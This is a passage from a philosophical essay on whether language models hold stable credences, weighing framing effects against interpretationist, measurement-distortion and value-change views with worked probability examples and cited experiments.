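This objection is less convincing than the one about cycles. Brain activity produces every human choice, yet we still explain choices by beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that beliefs can be useful in an explanation even when a lower-level explanation exists. As evidence, they cite cases where models use new names to refer to things, which Lederman and Mahowald find easier to explain by beliefs and intentions than by details of implementation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy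 of Language Models*, warn of a "redescription fallacy", the inference that models can do nothing but predict tokens because their initial training rewarded prediction. Token probabilities explain each answer once we have computed them, but we can't use them to predict in advance how the model will respond to a new wording. If attributing a credence to the model lets us predict that, the credence is a useful part of the explanation.

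Unstable answers are a problem for representationalists as well as interpretationists. Representationalists take a belief to be an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a state can count as a belief if it does not guide behaviour stably across prompts. They consider instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They mention two possible replies: that each conversation creates a separate agent, and that a model's outputs may differ from what it believes.

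### Whether models ought to be coherent

An agent can have beliefs and hold them irrationally, so the inconsistent answers this argument relies on don't by themselves show that beliefs are missing. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because he falls short of a standard that applies to him, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

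Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to continue text is arational. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of such a model only have to help it match its training text, which contains many falsehoods and contradictions. Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, so those states can be beliefs, and norms of coherence then apply to them. Most of the models in the framing experiments had further training, so Hofweber and colleagues would have reason to treat the models' inconsistencies as irrationality, provided that the training rewarded truthfulness.

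They also propose a way to define a model's credence in a proposition p. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability of answers that agree, as(p), with that of answers that disagree, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" leaves out evasive answers. Suppose we ask a model whether an operation will succeed, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20. Its credence in success is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. When we ask whether the operation will fail, it gives "yes" 0.32 and "no" 0.48, so its credence in failure is 0.40. The two credences add up to 1.15.

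Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave complement consistency out of the definition, so this model has two credences that break a norm. To show why the norm matters, they use the philosopher James Joyce's theorem that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. Here, the coherent pair is 0.675 and 0.325. Its summed squared error is 0.211 if the operation succeeds, compared with 0.223 for the original pair, and 0.911 if the operation fails, compared with 0.923. A model that aims at truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

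The definition does not refute the sceptic. It produces a number for every question, even for models that Hofweber and colleagues say have no beliefs. Applying it also requires giving the model a particular sentence, and two sentences that express the same proposition may yield different numbers. Whether either number is a degree of belief depends on whether it helps explain anything beyond the answer that produced it.

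Their account also bears on the suggestion that models pick up framing effects from human writing. Hofweber and colleagues point out that when a model reproduces these effects, it is hard to tell whether it is failing to be rational or modelling its training text well. In related work, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled, and its probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

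### Why general arguments do not settle the matter

Some sceptics reach their conclusion without looking at any answers. In an earlier paper, Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, and so cannot have beliefs in the full sense. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about which firms will do well. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict text.

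They do not conclude that models have beliefs. In some environments, accurate beliefs bring little advantage, and in others it is better not to form beliefs at all. They argue that it is largely an empirical question which of these a model's training resembles. Hofweber and colleagues would add that a model that tracks truth only as a means to prediction does not yet have beliefs, though this objection is weaker for models that raters have rewarded for being truthful.

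The reply works against arguments based on training alone, but not against the argument from framing, which starts from observed behaviour. But it does make that argument empirical. Experiments can measure how much and how regularly a model's choices depend on wording, and the results may differ between models.

### The comparison with people

People show framing effects too, and we still say they have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that the contradictions researchers find in models all occur in humans, who are also imperfect at turning vague beliefs into exact numbers and actions. If every failure of invariance ruled out belief, hardly anyone would have beliefs. This is a good reply to the strictest form of interpretationism, but it doesn't work against Chater, who accepts a similar conclusion about people.

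The comparison is less helpful as positive evidence that models have beliefs. People show framing effects, but a great deal of their other behaviour makes sense. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone whose regular investments in the stock market show that they expect it to rise, even if they never say so. Their point that models offer only text was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a goal into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning beliefs about the code. But these agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and their goals come from the user.

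People and models also differ in memory. Someone who sees both versions of the disease problem can notice the conflict, change one answer and remember the lesson. A model that answers them in two fresh conversations cannot, so in this respect its answers are more like those of two people than like one person's change of mind. Goldstein accepts that a model could become coherent within a single conversation, where each answer can take account of the earlier ones.

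Framing effects may also have different causes in people and models. If models learned these effects from human writing, they could show the human pattern without having the human combination of an underlying belief and a bias. Hofweber and colleagues make the related point that models learn from text full of contradictions, whereas people learn from a world that contains none.

### What the view predicts

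Smolin and Wilder turn the dispute into a test of whether one hidden number, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts the others. If the model has no coherent belief, the prediction should fail. A fair test has to allow for a regular bias. Suppose a model rates the chances of three patients at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 under gain wording and at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 under loss wording. The answers are inconsistent, but their order and spacing stay the same, so one credence per patient and a fixed correction account for all six numbers. On the view that there is no stable belief, the answers under loss wording should look more like 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and the first set would be little help in predicting them.

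This view also predicts that harmless paraphrases will disturb the answers in irregular ways, and that a model's bets will not match its stated probabilities even when the prizes are fixed. Researchers should find no signal inside the model that both stays the same when a claim is reworded and guides the answer. If Goldstein is right that the incoherence comes from next-word prediction itself, it should persist as models become more capable. A steady decline would suggest that the incoherence was a shortcoming of particular models.

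## The view that a stable credence is distorted on the way to the answer

According to a second view of framing, a language model has one credence in a proposition, and the wording of the question affects a step between that credence and the text the model writes. Similarly, a bathroom scale may show a different weight on thick carpet than on tiles, but this doesn't mean that the person standing on it has no definite weight.

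Psychologists have modelled people's answers in a similar way. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, use the formula

R = g(X, E)

where R is the probability a person reports, X is the underlying confidence and E is random error. The error can arise while the person searches memory or while they turn the result into a number. The rule g converts all this into a report, and higher confidence gives higher reports. To add framing, we can let g differ between the gain and loss versions of a question while X stays the same. Averaging many answers removes the random error, but the average under gain wording can still differ from the average under loss wording.

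Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, shows how to separate random error from lasting inconsistency. Seven models estimated the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, the probabilities from which it can be calculated. For example, the probability that a news report is true should equal

P(careful) × P(true if careful) + P(careless) × P(true if careless)

where "careful" and "careless" describe the source. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent. Some questions came in three neutral phrasings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

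For Claude Opus 5.5, the gap typically varied by 0.34 between phrasings, but the part that persisted across them was estimated at zero (95 percent interval 0 to 0.14), as we would expect from noisy readings of a coherent credence. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap of 0.28 persisted (0.10 to 0.40), so asking again would not remove it. The experiment shows how to recognise noise, but it does not test framing because the phrasings did not contrast gains with losses.

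Even a persistent gap between a model's answers is compatible with coherent credences. Suppose a model's credence that a source is careful is 0.8, and its credence in the source's report is 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.1 if not. Its overall credence in the report is then 0.74. If it shifts every probability it states a fifth of the way toward 0.5, it will say 0.69 when asked directly about the report, but its answers about the source and the two conditional probabilities will imply 0.65.

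### Competence and performance

The measurement picture relies on cognitive scientists' distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam out of anxiety, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating.

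Their main example for language models comes from Hu and Frank's experiments on grammar. One method asks a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, and often gives better results. Asking for a verdict adds a task unrelated to tracking grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) therefore suggests identifying a model's competence with the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and its performance with its answers to prompts.

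This is harder to apply to framing. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Using a scale from 0 to 100 is independent of having a credence, but recognising that a 30 percent chance of failure is a 70 percent chance of success is harder to count as auxiliary. If a model never makes that connection, it has attitudes to sentences rather than propositions, and there is no single credence for its answers to distort. The view can therefore be right only if the model makes the connection internally but its answer fails to reflect it.

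Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer what people would have chosen without their biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Assuming that a language model has a hidden coherent credence might be equally convenient, so defenders of this view need to say what distorts the credence and how.

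### Where the distortion could enter

One possible source of distortion is a model's lean towards a particular answer word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models on nine tasks in English, German and Polish, and found that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed the responses. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), current models can still lean strongly towards one answer, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". Researchers can often correct for this lean by measuring it on an input with no content and dividing it out.

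A lean of this kind could explain the model described earlier, whose credences of 0.75 in an operation's success and 0.40 in its failure added up to 1.15. The model could have a single coherent credence of 0.68 in success, along with a preference for "yes" that multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.41. The odds of "yes" would then be 3 for the question about success and 0.67 for the question about failure, which correspond to credences of 0.75 and 0.40.

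The number scale may also distort a stable credence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 percent of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68 percent of cases but was right in only 79 percent of those. When a model uses so few numbers, a tiny change in confidence could move its rating from 90 to 95, while a larger change could leave it at 95.

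Training may also shape what a model reports. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training on human ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. If raters prefer cautious replies to questions that mention failure, a model could learn to hedge in response to such wording without becoming less confident of success. This could explain the extra caution that Zhang and colleagues found under loss wording, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

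The last possible source of distortion is the rule that turns a credence into a recommendation. A model with a credence of 0.6 that an investment will succeed might recommend it at a decision threshold of 0.55 but not at 0.65. If loss wording raises the threshold, the advice can change while the credence stays at 0.6. But a threshold normally depends on how bad failure would be compared with how good success would be. If it rises because loss wording makes failure seem worse, the model now values the outcomes differently, and its answer accurately reflects that change.

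### Keeling and Street on attributing credences

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) is the fullest philosophical discussion of whether a model's answers reveal its credences. Keeling and Street defend three claims.

Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about all sorts of subjects, so they can't just mean the probability of the next token. Many also want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, beyond giving usefully calibrated numbers, and recognise that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

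Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credences" to mean real internal states that help cause behaviour, not just numbers that a theorist can derive from choices. Degrees of confidence might explain how a model navigates a simulated environment, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes don't settle the matter either, because a signal that tracks truth need not be a degree of belief.

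Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may fail to detect them. One method counts how often a model gives an answer in repeated runs, but that frequency depends on the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose "yes" scores one unit higher than "no" and these are the only possible tokens. The model then answers "yes" in 73 percent of runs at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. Its weights don't change, so presumably any credence stored in them doesn't either. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established mechanism that would make the frequencies match a credence.

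Another method, similar to the one Hofweber and colleagues use, derives a credence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Keeling and Street object that a model can also answer "probably" or "unlikely", and that there is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent probability of "yes" with a 12 percent probability of "probably". They also see no principled way to choose between equivalent questions that yield different probabilities, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and whether it is true that he did.

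If these doubts are justified and answers are unreliable indicators of credence, a change in the answers does not show that the credence changed or never existed. This helps the distortion view, but the same unreliability means that the answers cannot prove that a stable credence exists. Even an unchanged answer is weak evidence of one, since a model that answers 95 under both wordings may answer 95 to most questions.

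Keeling and Street are probably too dismissive of individual reports. They argue that a stated probability cannot directly indicate a credence because the model draws it at random from several it could have given. But in the model of Ariely and colleagues, random error makes a report less precise, not worthless. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a latent credence inferred from many answers. The stated probability is therefore informative about the model's other answers, but Keeling and Street could still ask whether it measures an internal state that causes those answers.

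### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone, and they propose looking inside. They give four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right on matters the model can be expected to know. It should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true.
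- Coherence: it should respect logic and probability, and should not change when a sentence is reworded with the same meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same value.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work across subjects, for example for the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it to produce its output. If researchers alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they represent the sentence as false, the model's answers about umbrellas should get worse.

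Framing bears most directly on the coherence criterion, which covers consistency across rewordings and between a claim and its negation. This criterion applies to the model's internal representation, so a model whose advice changes between "60 percent chance of success" and "40 percent chance of failure" has not failed the criterion if the representation stays the same.

Such a model would raise a question about use instead. If the representation stays fixed while the answers vary, something else must be influencing the answers, and the representation might not be influencing them at all. The other two criteria, accuracy and uniformity, are less relevant. A model can be accurate about cities and still be sensitive to framing. Uniformity concerns differences between subjects, so it would matter here only if gain-worded and loss-worded sentences needed different methods for reading the model's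 credence, in which case there might be no single representation to call the credence.

### Whether any answers could count against a hidden credence

The main objection to the distortion view is that we can posit a hidden credence behind any set of answers. In the yes-bias example, there are two answers and two unknowns, the credence and the strength of the bias, so we can find values that fit any two answers strictly between 0 and 1. If the model had given 0.90 to success and 0.80 to failure, we could have attributed to it a credence of 0.60 in success and a much stronger bias.

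A theorem about preferences makes the point more general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows everything an agent would do and wants to infer its goals. The observer has to separate the goals from the planner, the rule that turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goals fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the goals and produce that behaviour anyway.

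Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest combinations are absurd, such as an agent with no goals and a planner that produces all the behavior. Another combination, about as complex as the sensible one, reverses both the goals and the planner. The same reasoning applies to credences. A model that gives 0.9 to truths and 0.1 to falsehoods might believe what it reports, or it might believe the opposite and misreport everything, and its answers would be the same either way.

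We need assumptions beyond the behavioural evidence to choose between such explanations. The accuracy criterion is one such assumption, because it rules out explanations in which the model believes the opposite of every well-known fact. Activations also provide evidence that the observer in the theorem lacks.

The distortion view becomes testable once its defenders specify the form of the distortion in advance. Suppose they estimate from one operation that a preference for "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.41. If the model then assigns 0.90 to the success of another operation, they must predict that it will assign about 0.18 to that operation's failure. An answer of 0.40 would count against that bias. If they adjusted the bias's strength for every new question, their explanation could fit any pair of answers. Ariely and colleagues similarly get testable predictions from a very general formula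 by adding assumptions. For instance, they predict that averaging two people's estimates separates true statements from false ones better than averaging one person's estimates from two occasions, because two people are more likely to draw on different information.

The strongest support for this view would be an internal reading that meets three conditions. It should stay the same when the wording changes from gains to losses. It should also predict answers that researchers did not use to find it, since a signal for the topic "surgery" would stay the same too. Finally, altering it should change the model's behaviour as a change in credence would. For example, lowering the reading for "the operation will succeed" should make the model less willing to bet on success and more willing to bet on failure, under both wordings. The distortion view loses its support in a model if the best predictor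 of the answers shifts with the wording as much as the answers do, or if altering the fixed reading has no effect.

### What finding the credence would involve

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this kind of search propositional interpretability, which he describes as explaining a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and credences. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. An entry for a chess program might record a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win.

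For such an entry, researchers would have to identify the proposition, the attitude and its strength. Finding an active concept is not enough, because the concepts "operation" and "fail" may be active whether a model expects failure, fears it or only supposes it for the sake of argument. Chalmers draws on two conditions from philosophical theories of mental content. The information condition requires a state to vary with what it represents, and the use condition requires it to affect later processing in the right way.

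Probes mainly test whether a model's activations contain some information, and researchers can intervene on those activations to test whether the model uses it. In one of Chalmers's examples, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. That is good evidence of a belief-like state, but the rules of Othello determine what is on each square, so researchers can check the probe's readings against the board. They have no comparable record of how confident a model is that an operation will succeed, and Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend probing from belief to probabilities.

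Some apparent beliefs also depend on wording. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing the phrase "Rome has a tower called". Similarly, if an edit changed a model's answers about success but not about failure, that would suggest researchers had found something tied to particular wording.

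Chalmers thinks prompt-dependent answers suggest, on the face of it, that the model makes different judgements at different times, rather than that they hide a stable belief. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, he places such judgements in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. A thought log could show whether a framing effect changes the judgement or only the answer. If it recorded a credence of 0.7 in success under both wordings, the distortion would have to come after the judgement. If it recorded 0.7 under one and 0.5 under the other, the judgement would have changed, and any stable credence would have to be in the weights.

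## The view that gain-loss framing changes values or information, not credence

A model's answer can change with the wording even if the model has a stable credence and reports it accurately. Whether it recommends an operation, for instance, depends on how likely it thinks success is, but also on how bad it considers failure and what else it infers about the case from the question. On a third view of framing, gain and loss wording changes these other factors and not the credence. The disease problem is the clearest example, because its text states every probability.

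### The disease problem in prospect theory

Prospect theory explains the reversal in the disease problem without any change in credence. It assumes that people value outcomes as changes from a reference point, and that wording can move this point. "200 people will be saved" invites readers to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains. "400 people will die" invites them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. Kühberger gives the value function v with the median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992:

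v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life adds slightly less value than the one before. The factor 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the reversal appears without them:

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 |
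| Loss wording | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −417.7 |

The sure option is worth more under gain wording and the gamble is worth more under loss wording, while the credence that the gamble will succeed is 1/3 throughout. This reversal comes from the curve, on which losing 600 people is only 1.43 times as bad as losing 400. The greater weight of losses plays no part, because the factor 2.25 multiplies both values in the bottom row and any other positive number would lead to the same choice.

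With these parameters, the threshold of confidence a person needs to choose the gamble is 0.38 under gain wording and 0.30 under loss wording. A person whose credence in success is 1/3 therefore rejects the gamble under gain wording and takes it under loss wording. An observer who assumed a fixed threshold would wrongly conclude that the wording had changed the person's credence. If the gamble had a 1/2 chance of success, the same person would take it under both wordings.

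The factor 2.25 does matter when a choice can lead to either a gain or a loss. Suppose an investment will win or lose the same amount. Someone who weighs the two equally should invest if the chance of success is above 50 percent, but someone who gives the loss 2.25 times the weight needs a chance above 69 percent. If loss wording makes a model weigh losses this heavily, it would reject an investment with a 60 percent chance of success that it would otherwise accept. Changed values could therefore explain both why loss wording increased gambling in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios and why it made Zhang and colleagues' models more cautious.

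Choices alone can't show that framing changed values. Venture theory, a rival theory that Kühberger mentions, explains framing effects through decision weights alone. A decision weight need not be a credence, since someone may sincerely say that a chance is 1/3 and still treat it as smaller when choosing. When Kühberger and a colleague asked people to evaluate each option separately, the wording changed how they rated the sure option but had little effect on how they rated the gamble, a result that fits prospect theory less well.

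### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

Prospect theory assumes that both versions describe the same outcomes. In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. Suppose a reader of the first version thinks the sure option is equally likely to save 200 or 300 people. It then saves 250 on average, more than the gamble's 200. If the same reader thinks 400 or 500 deaths equally likely in the other version, the sure option saves only 150 on average, fewer than the gamble. This reader has different expectations in the two cases only because the two sentences express different propositions to them, so there is no single credence that the wording could have changed.

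Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent of his participants chose the sure option in the gain version and 26 percent in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, as he predicted, but the reduction was not statistically significant with about 38 people in each group.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with "exactly" added to the text and about 98 people per group, and still found a strong framing effect. They also report results from a colleague who uses this wording in class every year. Over two years and 250 students, 63 percent chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 percent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors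 nor mistakes*, add that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where it is implausible that people read a stated sum as a minimum. The "at least" reading may influence some people, but it does not explain most of the effect.

A related explanation is that the sure option is only half described. The gamble's description covers both possible results, while "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. Kühberger found that the framing effect disappeared when he completed the sure option's description or removed part of the gamble's. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 combinations of gain and loss descriptions in samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse depending on what the descriptions included. But a later replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist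 when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found an effect even when both options were fully described in the gain and loss versions. Missing information is therefore only part of the explanation, and Druckman's finding that a complete description removes the effect does not hold generally.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Even if two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances, a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this information leakage. They argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice.

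Suppose a patient who updates by Bayes' rule thinks a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the usual one. Doctors give the survival rate 80 percent of the time for better treatments and 40 percent of the time for worse ones, and otherwise give the mortality rate. If the patient hears that 85 percent survive, the probability that the treatment is better than usual rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. If the patient hears that 15 percent die, it falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. In both cases, the patient can have a credence of 0.85 in surviving. The wording changes a different credence, that the treatment is better than usual, but this doesn't show that the credence is unstable, because the wording is evidence about how the treatments compare.

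The argument depends on speakers choosing their words in this way. *Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie, 2008) describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83 percent of people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 percent of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever is more abundant than they expected.

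Listeners respond to this habit. In another experiment, people had one full and one empty cup and poured water from one to the other. They were more likely to hand the experimenter the cup that had started full when asked for a "half-empty" cup than when asked for a "half-full" one. Most had no idea what the experiment was about, so the inference doesn't seem to require deliberate thought.

Word choice can also reveal the speaker's attitude. An earlier study found that people gave a research team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe such a team, they were much more likely to mention successes if the team was impressive than if it was incompetent, even though the success rate was the same. So a manager who offers more money after hearing "30 successes" is responding to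 a real sign of the speaker's opinion.

People who are better at such inferences also show larger framing effects, at least with one kind of wording. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which subtly present boys as the standard. Among 597 American adults, those better at working out what a speaker's word order implied were more likely to judge the group presented as the standard to be naturally better at maths. But the effect was weaker among people who said these sentences had influenced their judgement, possibly because they noticed the stereotype and rejected it.

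The evidence is much thinner for the disease problem itself. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81 percent described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But nearly everyone described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, whereas the standard problem uses the same frame for both options. An information account has to explain why people would take a description of both options in terms of lives saved as a recommendation of the sure one. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this, so the account is better supported for attribute framing than for risky choices.

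Language models learn from text by people who choose their words in these ways, so they may have learned the same inferences. A user who writes that an investment has a 40 percent chance of not paying off may be more worried than one who writes that it has a 60 percent chance of paying off, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account. Zhang and colleagues assigned the wording themselves, so it was not evidence about a real user, but the models had no information indicating this. Such an inference could also explain why telling the models to work out both probabilities removed only about a third of the changes in advice, because the arithmetic would supply the missing number without changing what the phrasing implied about the user.

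### Worded scenarios and purely mathematical ones

Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* tested whether the subject of a decision matters when the numbers stay the same. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, one with extended reasoning and one without, chose between a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50 percent chance of 1 point and a 25 percent chance of 2 points. In the loss versions, most options prevented or recovered losses of the same size. Each model made every choice 25 times. The table shows how often they chose the safe option.

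| Scenario | Safe option, gain version (%) | Safe option, loss version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 | 8.0 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 | 25.2 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0 | 24.8 |
| Business merger | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| Trade route | 82.1 | 88.0 |
| Career change | 41.6 | 87.2 |

In the championship game and the border dispute, the models took more risks in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. In the career scenario, all five models did the opposite. The probabilities and points were the same in every scenario, so a value function that depends only on the numbers and on whether they are gains or losses cannot produce both patterns. If values explain the results, they must also depend on what is at stake.

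There is some evidence that the models treated the options as equal in expected value and still chose differently. In one response to a military scenario, o3 calculated that each option was worth 0.5 points on average, then chose a military response, citing deterrence. In another, it made the same calculation but chose negotiation, citing guaranteed progress without the risk of escalation. These stated reasons may not be what caused the choices, but they at least show that a model can give the same probabilities both times and reach different decisions by appealing to different considerations.

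Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. Given the option to declare the choices equally good, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one, both always picked the certain outcome, whether or not the problem started from a loss. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios, since the models could do the mathematics.

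However, the mathematical version removes more than language, because its prompt also defines the value of a change as V(Δ) = Δ, so that twice the change is worth twice as much. This rules out the curved values that produce the reversal in prospect theory. The forced choice is a slightly better test, because the models could break the tie however they liked and still showed no framing effect. But even the loss version listed only improvements of 0.5, 1 or 2 points from a lower starting position, which is a weak way to present a loss. A better test would use the same notation without telling the model how to value the outcomes.

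The worded scenarios have a different problem. Their gain and loss versions often describe different facts. In the championship game, the team is tied in one version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other. A team that is far behind has good reason to try something drastic. A worker whose industry is collapsing also has more reason to take a secure job than one with opportunities in a growing field. These results show that models respond to circumstances, as any sensible adviser would, but they don't test description invariance. The border dispute comes closer to testing it, since State B has occupied the disputed region in both versions, but only the loss version says the land rightfully belongs to State A.

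Payne's results therefore support the claim that choices can change while the stated probabilities stay fixed. They don't show how much of the change comes from wording rather than the facts, or whether the change works through values or information.

### Whether framing effects can be rational

If wording changes a model's values, the model may choose differently even though the outcomes are the same. McKenzie and colleagues argue that calling this a mistake assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Few people have such precise values. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which they would be indifferent between the hat and the money. If an agent has no ranking of two options, choosing differently under different wordings doesn't mean that either choice was wrong. The same holds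 for an agent in the disease problem who cares only about the expected number of survivors, because the options are then equally good to that agent.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in his book *Frame It Again* (2020). He argues that it can be rational to value the same thing differently under two descriptions even when we know that they describe the same thing. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail for Troy. The argument runs roughly as follows:

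1. Agamemnon can see the sacrifice as obeying Artemis or as murdering his daughter. He knows that these are the same act.
2. Each description draws attention to real reasons. The first brings out his duties to the goddess and his army, and the second his duties as a father.
3. He prefers obeying Artemis to failing his army, but he prefers failing his army to murdering his daughter.
4. If neither description captures everything that matters, he has no neutral description from which to settle the conflict. Considering both is then part of thinking carefully about the decision.

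On this account, Agamemnon's preference between the same two acts depends on how they are described, but he is not confused about the facts, and his credences about what will happen can stay the same. This is the purest form of the view that framing changes values.

The example differs from gain-loss wording because "obeying Artemis" and "murdering his daughter" emphasise different features of an act, whereas "70 percent success" and "30 percent failure" report the same figure. Kühberger thinks different preferences are harder to defend in the gain-loss case. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, Bermúdez applies his argument to problems of self-control, fairness and cooperation, and does not use it to explain simple risky-choice framing. His argument shows that a framing effect can be rational when values conflict. To apply it to a model's advice, we would have to identify two considerations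 that the wording brings out and that the model has no settled way of weighing.

Experiments by McKenzie and colleagues cast doubt on Kahneman's view that people who show framing effects wish they didn't. In one, people answered both versions of a modified disease problem, and about 20 percent changed their choice. They then saw the versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. Those who had changed their choice gave an average rating of 1.3, compared with 0.1 for the others. Arguments for and against description invariance made almost no difference to these ratings. The results cover only the 53 percent of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may have been defending the choices they had just made. Still, the results count against treating every changed choice as a mistake the person would want to correct.

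### Where the view stops, and how to test it

The view explains changes in a model's choices and advice better than changes in its stated probabilities. How bad it would be for an operation to fail doesn't affect how likely it is to fail. If a model gives the same event different probabilities under two wordings, changed values don't explain this well unless they distort the model's judgement. In that case, its credence or its report has changed too.

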